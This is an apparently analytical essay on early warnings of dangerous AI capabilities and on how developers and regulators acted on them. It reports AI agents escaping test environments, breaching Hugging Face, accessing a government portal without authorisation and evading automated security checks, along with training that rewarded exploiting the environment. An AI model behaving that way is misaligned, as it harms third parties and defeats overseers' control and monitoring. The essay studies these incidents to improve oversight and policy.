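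In June 2025, before it had a finding about any particular product, OpenAI gave notice that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, according to its own account a year later. It set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for users, and treated it as High capability in biology. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

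Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was assuming its new models could reach the "High" level of cyber capability. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in that category about two months later.

Planning on the assumption of danger avoids arguments about whether a particular score is high enough. However, it works only for measures a developer is willing to take routinely. A company can put filters on every new model, but it can't stop training each time in case the next model is dangerous.

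### A release limited to defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It offered the model to a limited group of companies and other organisations for defensive security work. The main warning sign was that the model had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

The flaws the model found are much stronger evidence than a test score, because the people who maintain the software can check whether they are real. They left little doubt that the model had the capability. Anthropic couldn't know how many attackers would use the model if they had it, but its decision to limit access didn't depend on that number. Defenders needed time to repair the flaws, and limiting access gave them some.

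The restricted release didn't give defenders much time. Less than five months later, OpenAI had a model at the highest level of cyber capability on its own scale. A restricted release is timely only if defenders finish their repairs before a competitor releases a similar model.

Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so the company acted on a warning it could have ignored under its own rules. This is a point in favour of leaving room for judgement.

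### The signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several indications that its testing was going wrong before its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) all draw on the company's own investigation, and together they give this sequence:

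| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. | Testing continues. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert that staff trace to agents using the message board. | On-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins. | None |
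| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak. | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. | The next day, OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool raises another alert. | OpenAI finds evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and says so publicly the next day. |

The company had about six weeks to act between the sighting in May and the breach, and two weeks after the alert in June. Neither sign identified Hugging Face as the target, but stopping the evaluation would have prevented the breach whatever the agents did next. Some agents had already escaped their test environment, so no one needed to forecast whether they might. The June alert was therefore specific, probable and early enough for the company to stop the evaluation, and it reached people who considered doing so.

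OpenAI acknowledged that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight is a fair defence when a sign looked harmless at the time, but staff knew in June that agents were communicating in a way nobody had approved. If pausing one evaluation would have caused as little disruption as it seems, even a small chance of serious harm would have justified it. An investigator would still want to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing.

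It is still unclear why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have misunderstood the alert, or understood it and thought it unimportant. Better monitoring would help only in the first case.

Press accounts suggest that model escapes had become almost ordinary at OpenAI. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that an anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out before and that the company always tried to patch the gaps. People who spoke to Reuters said that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, on a system that nobody monitored by default, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. A developer that treats each escape as a fault to repair may never consider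 what it could learn about its models from repeated escapes.

OpenAI's investigation of the series also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their normal tools failed. Letting such behaviour continue could therefore make the next escape more likely, a risk that developers overlook when they consider each alert on its own.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. It had run the models without those safeguards because it expected the models to stay inside the test environment.

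In another case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government medical services portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found out 54 days later, during a review of its models' activity, and informed the Australian government 30 days after that. The authorities said that no personal data had been accessed. OpenAI was slow to detect this incident, whereas in the other June case the problem was how people responded to an alert.

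### Two findings about Astra

OpenAI evaluated Astra internally for several days in early August. Based on the results and the views of experts, it concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the finding was preliminary. OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

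OpenAI acted on the weaker finding immediately. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release, and describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

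OpenAI estimated on 18 August that its new monitoring required roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the monitored models used to produce their answers. A significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, and the company was moving safety research to the secure systems first. That order makes sense because a halt that also stops safety research can delay the evidence needed to lift it.

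The cause of the larger pauses is less clear. OpenAI had suspended some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons. In Axios' paraphrase, it stressed to reporters that the new measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach. The finding about Astra came only 17 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, so nobody can tell whether the evaluation alone would have led to the same pauses.

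On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. Astra scored 100 per cent on one benchmark, but this settled little because OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material before, and a perfect score can't show how much more a model could do. The company built a new set of 20 more recent problems, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also had specialists test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, where the model found unknown flaws and developed working attacks.

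The specialists' results come closest to the danger that OpenAI's threshold describes. But the published examples cover only a few systems, so counting them as "many" required judgement. That decision seems reasonable, because testing dozens more systems would have taken time and might not have changed it.

OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September but initially limited its advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The company accepted that this would also obstruct some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) cites agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems while AI-assisted attacks increase as examples.

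Tests of Astra's safeguards help explain why OpenAI wanted that limit. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five times would have a 36 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore restricted who could use the most dangerous capabilities and added classifiers to check for misuse.

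It also tested whether the model would attack its surroundings when given very hard tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model that made no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. A model could also have behaved better than it would elsewhere if it recognised the test.

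OpenAI got the warning in time to act before the release, but late for making development safer. It had treated its models as High since February, about six months before it could no longer rule out Critical. If it had built the stronger isolation and monitoring in those months, it might have needed a shorter pause in August. OpenAI could have used the High level as an alert threshold for Critical, but appears to have used it mainly to decide on safeguards for public products.

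### An indicator that did not trigger

In September 2026 Anthropic found that AI had not produced a sustained twofold speed-up of its research. But by the company's own measure, Claude was leading 26 per cent of that research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The two results are compatible, because Claude's share of the work could exceed a quarter without research as a whole moving twice as fast. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. To double the speed, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast.

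The share of work led by Claude is more useful, though, for anyone who wants time to respond. Confirming a *sustained* doubling in the pace of research takes months, during which AI would already be accelerating the research. If Claude led half the work and did it instantly, that alone would double the pace. A developer could therefore set an alert well below 50 per cent and investigate when the share reached it.

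Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so a change in the rating models could change the results. That matters less for an alert that prompts a closer look than for a threshold that stops training. The indicator is also an unclear sign of danger, since faster research could lead to better safeguards as well as more dangerous models. Taking no drastic action was defensible, but the indicator's rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is a good reason to prepare.

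### The September halt

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot without permission. Business Today reports that the company's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

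At least two hours passed after the reviewer started work, so detection was no longer the main cause of delay. The gap was far longer than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's August rule, though that rule may not have covered this alert. OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening.

The investigation also found earlier cases of the same kind, and Mediafax reports that the monitoring had not assigned all of them the expected severity. People had also sometimes misread the alerts, because they judged the danger by whether the agent had completed its task. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, they took this to mean that its attempt to get outside had failed, even though it had already contacted an external service.

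The harm in September seems to have been slight, and the warning sign resembled those in May and June that had not led to a halt. But the Hugging Face breach had since given OpenAI good evidence that an agent outside its permitted area might attack someone, so it was rational to act on weaker suspicion than before. OpenAI could have reached much the same view before July, however, by asking what an escaped model with strong cyber skills might do.

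The halt also turned up evidence that justified it. Before restarting, OpenAI had its own models attack the systems meant to contain them, and the models found ways out, including some the company had left open after July. According to Infobae, they found considerably fewer new weaknesses as the campaign continued. Such a decline is a sensible reason to end a halt because it depends on test results rather than a date. It is still an incomplete one, and OpenAI warned that future models might find weaknesses it doesn't yet know about.

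OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access from then on, using a stored collection of web content instead. It also said it would not resume training the model involved. InfoCom reports that the company later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had made the decision without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

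### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This warning was about behaviour more than capability. A model only slightly more capable than its predecessor can be much more dangerous if it is less likely to stay within its restrictions. OpenAI had presented the first Astra as its most aligned model so far, so the result also showed that good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next.

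Holding GPT-6.1 Astra back was an obvious remedy, and OpenAI decided to do so before the public could use the model. However, it has not published how often the model exceeded its limits, or how often would be too much. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote only that it holds back models like this one when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". It did not specify what would have to improve before a release.

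### What OpenAI's replay can show

By November, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models across most internal and public uses, including all internal deployments with tools. To see whether this would have helped in July, the company ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, Business Today reports. The actual breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point.

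If people had then taken two and a half hours to stop the run, as they did in September, they would still have prevented the breach with more than a day to spare. If they had instead let the evaluation continue, as they did in June, the early alert would have achieved nothing. The replay tests only detection, but the most consequential mistake before the breach was a decision made after detection.

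The replay result should also be treated with caution because OpenAI built the new system after studying this incident, so the system should be expected to recognise it. The replay also does not show how many false alarms the system raises in ordinary work, which affects how seriously people will take the next alert. Agents that encountered the new monitoring in a live run might behave differently from those in the recording. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the July agents had evaded automated security checks while making less effort to avoid people.

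OpenAI can also now carry out a decision to stop more quickly. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. This would have shortened the September delay very little if most of that time went into deciding whether to give the order.

### Scores, judgement and incidents

Only Google's 2025 alert clearly followed from a test score crossing a preset threshold. In the other evaluation cases, experts decided what the results meant, usually because the tests could no longer show that a model was safe. Scores are still useful. OpenAI and Anthropic used them to identify which models needed expert attention, and without them a developer might start its expert tests too late.

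Incidents affected training more than evaluations did. Evaluations mostly led to filters, security controls and limits on access, while the broadest halts followed the Hugging Face breach and the September escape. The main exception was the August finding about Astra, which led OpenAI to pause some internal work within a day. The difference is partly reasonable, because an incident shows that a failure can happen outside a test and often reveals how it happened. A capability evaluation leaves more doubt about whether anyone, or the model itself, would use the capability to cause harm.

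Companies with similar evidence have made different decisions about whether to pause. After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic paused its own general releases in November.

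Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the developers, who have reasons to describe their tests favourably and to publicise precautions more readily than warnings they dismissed. The Hugging Face incident is the best documented, partly because others were involved. By 29 July, OpenAI had brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its account, and METR and Redwood to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face and journalists added further details.

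Outside groups are gaining more access to developers' models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If even a fraction of the others are comparable to that breach, the known cases are a poor guide to how often warnings occur and people ignore them.

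The new agreements may not reveal why someone dismissed an alert. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The employees' reasoning is the most important evidence still missing about the decision on 27 June. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

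### The cases compared

Each verdict below applies to the measure in its row. "Probable enough" means the known evidence seems sufficient for that measure, even if the developer gave no figure.

| Case | Indicator and finding | Action and timing | Specific? | Probable enough? | Timely? | Clear action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Planning trial and other tests; weapons threshold not ruled out | Filters and tighter security, in place at release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
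| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Cyber tests; alert threshold reached | Faster work on safeguards; release unchanged | Partly | Yes | Yes, perhaps over a year early | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Models approaching High in biology; no definitive evidence | Safeguards at release, about a month after the first notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Serious flaws found in real software | Access limited to selected organisations from the start | Partly | Yes | Yes, but only for a few months | Yes, though no rule required it |
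| Signs before the Hugging Face breach, May–June 2026 | Agents outside their permitted area; staff judged that no stop was needed | Evaluation continued; breach followed the signs by six and two weeks | Enough to stop the test | Yes | Yes | Yes, but staff rejected it |
| Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical level not ruled out, then confirmed | Some work paused within a day; limited release after 27 days | Yes | Yes | For release, but late for development | Yes |
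| Anthropic's research speed, September 2026 | No sustained doubling; Claude leads 26% of the work | No drastic measure | Partly | Not for a halt | Doubtful, because a doubling takes months to confirm | Only to prepare |
| OpenAI's training incident, September 2026 | Agent reached a public chatbot | Run stopped after about 2.5 hours; 11-day halt | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Model did not reliably stay within its limits | Planned October release shelved | Partly | Not public | Yes, for release | Yes, but with no public condition for release |

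## When can a regulator act on a warning?

A regulator rarely has as much freedom to act on a warning as an AI company does. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview although its own rules didn't require it, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing the results that worried it. A regulator needs a law that allows the measure it takes, and it may have to defend its reasons in court with evidence that came mostly from the company it wants to restrain.

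Judges check those reasons. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled against the US Department of Defense for labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The court found that the department had retaliated against the company for insisting on safety limits that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The case wasn't about a dangerous capability, but a developer could also go to court over a blocked release. OpenAI paused some work on Astra within a day of a cannot-rule-out finding. A regulator would find it harder to defend such a finding before a judge, because it mainly reports what the tests failed to show.

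A regulator does have the advantage that it can restrain many companies at once. In the earlier cost-loss example, a $2.5 billion delay was worthwhile only above a 50 per cent probability of danger if a rival was about to release an equally capable model. If a regulator delays three such developers together, the cost rises to $7.5 billion, but the delay again averts half of the $100 billion loss, so the threshold falls to 15 per cent. At a 30 per cent probability of danger, the regulator could therefore justify a delay that no single developer could. This works only if the regulator's authority covers every developer that might release such a model, and no single government can be sure of that.

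### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, with no revenue test. In practice, the trigger is usually compute, because the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute.

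The notice can arrive before training begins but, like other general indicators, it doesn't identify a danger. More specific information comes later. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Signatories also give the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the market.

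That report could contain an early warning. In its account of how it meets the code, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users might get from a model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. The Commission may therefore learn of such a doubt before any harm occurs, though perhaps only on the day the model is released.

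Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and its powers increase in four steps:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel can raise an alert if it suspects a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level.
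3. It can ask for safeguards if those tests give rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
4. It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

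"Concrete identifiable risk" means that the risk must be specific, and "serious and substantiated concern" sets a standard of probability, though without a number. That standard requires more than suspicion but much less than proof that an attack will happen. The Act attaches no separate standard of evidence to the fourth step, even though it is the harshest, and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission must also act proportionately, so it would have to explain why milder measures wouldn't be enough. In 2002, EU judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed and ruled that regulators may act before the science is settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A test result that another team can repeat should meet that standard, while a forecast from general benchmark scores might not.

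The Act is weaker before a model's release because it mainly concerns models on the market. OpenAI interprets its legal duties as covering models it has deployed externally, and internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. The agents that breached Hugging Face in July were running in an internal evaluation, so the Commission's strongest powers may only partly cover that kind of danger.

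### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and all three rely mainly on disclosure. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU figure. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

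The framework has to explain how the developer defines its capability thresholds, but the state sets none of its own. An assessed capability therefore has legal consequences only if the developer's framework specifies them. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could raise a threshold just before a release and publish the justification a few weeks later.

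California's other trigger is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
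- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can serve as an early warning, since the others require harm. It is also the only one that might cover the Hugging Face breach, which apparently injured nobody. Lawyers could dispute whether evading automated checks counts as deceiving the developer, and whether a cyber evaluation is a test "designed to elicit" that behaviour. If the breach qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. OpenAI had publicly announced its role two weeks earlier.

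Employees may be a better source of early warnings. California protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from such a risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and nobody has to be hurt first. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. If there were another alert like the one on 27 June, a worried tester could send the state the reasoning that the company's report leaves out.

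New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed this complaint by following California's act. Her complaint is reasonable, because if a regulator can't specify what a company must do, neither the company nor a judge can tell whether it is complying.

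The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and covers the same four kinds of incident. But developers must report within 72 hours, and that period can begin once they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. California also lets developers choose "another reasonable schedule" for their quarterly summaries, whereas in New York the supervising office must agree to one. Even three months is a long time between summaries. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 70 per cent in that time.

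Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This resembles a licence, but the state checks ownership and contact details rather than whether the model is dangerous, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office within the Department of Financial Services can make rules, and this power may prove more important than the filing requirement. The office may consider additional reporting duties, so it might be able to require developers to notify it whenever a model reaches an alert threshold, before any incident occurs.

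Illinois SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* again uses compute to determine which companies count as frontier developers. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

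Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audits do not begin until 2028, according to *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). An auditor might discover that a company ignored an alert its framework required it to act on. But the audit covers compliance with the framework, so a company with a very permissive framework could pass.

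| Law | What brings a developer under it | What prompts a report | What the government can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capability, presumed from compute above 10^25 | Reaching the compute threshold; a serious incident; release, under the code | Demand documents, test the model, ask for safeguards, restrict or withdraw it, fine |
| California | Compute above 10^26; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | An incident; release; every three months for internal use | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
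| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California, with faster incident reports | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; add reporting rules |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Compute and revenue | As in New York | Sue for the same amounts as New York; rely on yearly audits from 2028 |

The California and New York acts give officials information but no power to stop a dangerous release. California's legislature wrote that incident reports would help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's legislature reused the sentence but shortened this phrase to "monitor effectively", which describes both laws more accurately.

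### How warnings reach governments

Governments also test models themselves. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute, will evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cyber threats before their public release. A government tester has no product to sell and may have access to secret intelligence about attackers.

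The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the European Commission gave contracts to METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp, a US company that looks for ways to misuse AI models. They will build tools to help officials judge the changing level of risk, and officials want to know about any sign that a model is evading human oversight. Few organisations can do this work, and METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. METR's head, Beth Barnes, argues publicly that even a 1 per cent risk of an AI takeover would be unacceptable. Her view needn't bias METR's measurements, but accountable officials should decide how much risk is acceptable. Otherwise a developer could argue in court that its critics had both run the test and set the standard.

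Some warnings are more useful to the people who defend against an attack than to a regulator. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, would send such warnings along a fixed route. *Dual-use* capabilities can serve both attack and defence, such as finding flaws in software. The route has three stages:

1. A *finder*, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers the capability and reports it. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
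2. A *coordinator* inside the US government collects the reports and passes on the important ones.
3. *Defenders*, mostly government agencies in working groups with a named lead, analyse the report and respond.

Suppose a researcher finds that a model can break into a common brand of hospital pump. The researcher tells the coordinator, which alerts the health and cybersecurity agencies. The agencies then ask the manufacturer to fix the flaw before attackers find it. As long as the evidence identifies what needs fixing, it can be weaker than a restriction on the model would require, because nobody has to prove that the model is too dangerous to release.

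The proposal is modeled on the way software companies handle reports of security flaws, but an AI capability is harder to repair than a bug. If a model can find flaws in general, it will find others after a pump maker fixes one. The coordinator's list of dangerous capabilities would also be a target for theft. The coordinator could easily receive more reports than it can use, so the proposal calls for developers and agencies to agree on a common language for describing and ranking them. It also calls for Congress to assign the coordinator and strengthen the reporting duties.

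Parts of this idea are gaining support. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the executive branch act as a clearinghouse that helps companies decide which weaknesses to fix first, and says a White House order of June 2026 begins to outline this role. After the Hugging Face breach, CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, called for more information to reach the government and for a larger CAISI. It warned that policymakers may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

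In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models capable of overwhelming many cyber defences were months away. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) reports that they urged organisations to repair faulty software, replace old systems and limit access to critical ones. The agencies named no model or target, but their warning, like the earthquake forecast, was enough to justify general precautions.

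### A council that would have to decide

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, wants someone to combine all these weak signals. Her essay *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) proposes a weekly "AI risks council" of technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. Members would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and Chinese models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what to do now if it were true.

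Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in that evidence, and the steps that would reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be responsible for what happened next. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response, or bring the most serious risks to the president's attention.

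Easterly argues from past disasters that if people can prevent the worst outcomes at all, they will have to act before the evidence is complete. Before the attacks of September 2001, the US government had separate pieces of information about suspicious students at flight schools, al-Qaeda operatives in the country and an imminent plot, but nobody put them together. Engineers had warned about the space shuttle Challenger's seals in cold weather, and analysts had predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the defences at Fukushima. In her view, institutions discount such evidence because acting before the danger is certain looks expensive or alarmist.

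Her examples have the same weakness as the predictions in *Warnings*, because all of them came true. Almost any week's incidents will fit some plausible and frightening explanation, and most such explanations will be wrong. Easterly accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action, and the official's powers are suitably modest. A few more tests are worthwhile even when the explanation is unlikely. The proposal would therefore help most with the problem OpenAI had in June, when staff saw the signs but nobody had to justify continuing the evaluation to a senior person.

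The council would need no new agency or statute, so the government could set it up quickly. But without a statute, it would probably have to rely on companies to attend and share bad news with officials and competitors. TechTarget reports that some companies have already hesitated to give the White House sensitive information about AI and cybersecurity. Easterly replies that her agency persuaded fierce competitors to share threat information through a similar partnership. But those companies were mostly describing attacks by outsiders, which is easier than telling competitors that their own models have behaved badly.

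### The American preference for voluntary measures

The federal government has so far mostly asked companies to cooperate. *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (Easterly, 2026) recounts that in May President Trump was about to sign an order asking companies to submit new models for review before release. He cancelled it hours beforehand, saying it might hold back the private sector, and later signed a similar order with a shorter review. Federal agencies then had to write a framework for the reviews. *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu) reports that a White House official said they had finished by the 1 August deadline, but the government hadn't published the text when that article appeared.

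There are other reasons for this approach besides Trump's concern about business. Tests go out of date quickly, so a law that required a particular test might force companies to run it long after every model could pass. Officials can change a voluntary arrangement in weeks. Companies may also be more candid with a tester who can't fine them, just as pilots report more mistakes when they don't expect punishment. And a review that delays every model delays the harmless ones too.

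However, a company can leave a voluntary scheme just when a bad result makes the scheme most useful. The least careful developers never have to join, and the careful ones take on burdens that their rivals avoid. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that in October Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing compulsory. They also wanted agencies to test more rigorously whether models can escape from isolated environments. When a framework is unpublished, outsiders also can't tell what a company agreed to do if a review finds a danger.

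The government has also shown it will intervene without settled rules. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Regan calls this one of the most far-reaching actions any government has taken over an AI model's capabilities. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable, the public model.

If that was the reason, the warning was specific about the weakness and came while Anthropic could still restrict the model. The order fit the warning less well, because anyone who knew the method could use it, including Americans, and a foreign attacker could pretend to be American. Repairing the safeguard, or suspending cyber help for unvetted users, would have matched the danger more closely. The order may have rested on secret evidence about foreign attackers, which would make it more sensible, but a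 company can't prepare for a threshold that nobody has told it about. A country with only voluntary rules may therefore be less predictable for business than one with a published list of powers.

### One finding in Brussels and Sacramento

Suppose a government institute tests a model eight weeks before its release. Given only the name of a target, the model breaks into six of ten well-protected test networks. Its predecessor broke into one. (This finding and the figures below are invented.) As it stands, the result fails at least two of the four questions, because it names no attacker and recommends no measure. The institute therefore adds to it:

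| Question | What the institute writes |
|---|---|
| Has the warner named the danger? | "Criminal groups without specialists could use this model to shut down regional hospitals, whose networks are about as secure as our test networks." |
| How probable is it? | "We put the chance of at least $1 billion in damage within a year of release at 5 to 15 per cent." |
| Is there time to act? | "The developer plans to release the model in eight weeks and could restrict its cyber features in three." |
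| Is it clear who should do what? | "The developer should limit advanced cyber help to vetted users from the first day." |

In the EU, the institute's finding would be a good basis for an alert from the scientific panel, since the risk is concrete and identifiable. The Commission could ask for the developer's own test results at once. But it can't use the institute's finding as grounds for new safeguards, because the Act first requires an evaluation under the Commission's own powers. The Commission would have to repeat enough of the work to support that evaluation, perhaps with its hired specialists.

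If the documents took two weeks, the tests took four weeks and discussions with the developer took another two, the Commission would finish on the day of release. If restricting the cyber features then took three more weeks, the safeguard would be late unless the developer had started work on it during the tests. The Commission could still ask for a restriction after release if the model ran on the developer's servers, but a restriction would come too late if the developer had published the weights.

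If the result is confirmed, the Commission could reasonably ask for vetted access. A 5 to 15 per cent probability is serious when the harm includes closed hospitals, and the measure would not affect most users. Withdrawing the whole model would be much harder to justify unless the vetting failed.

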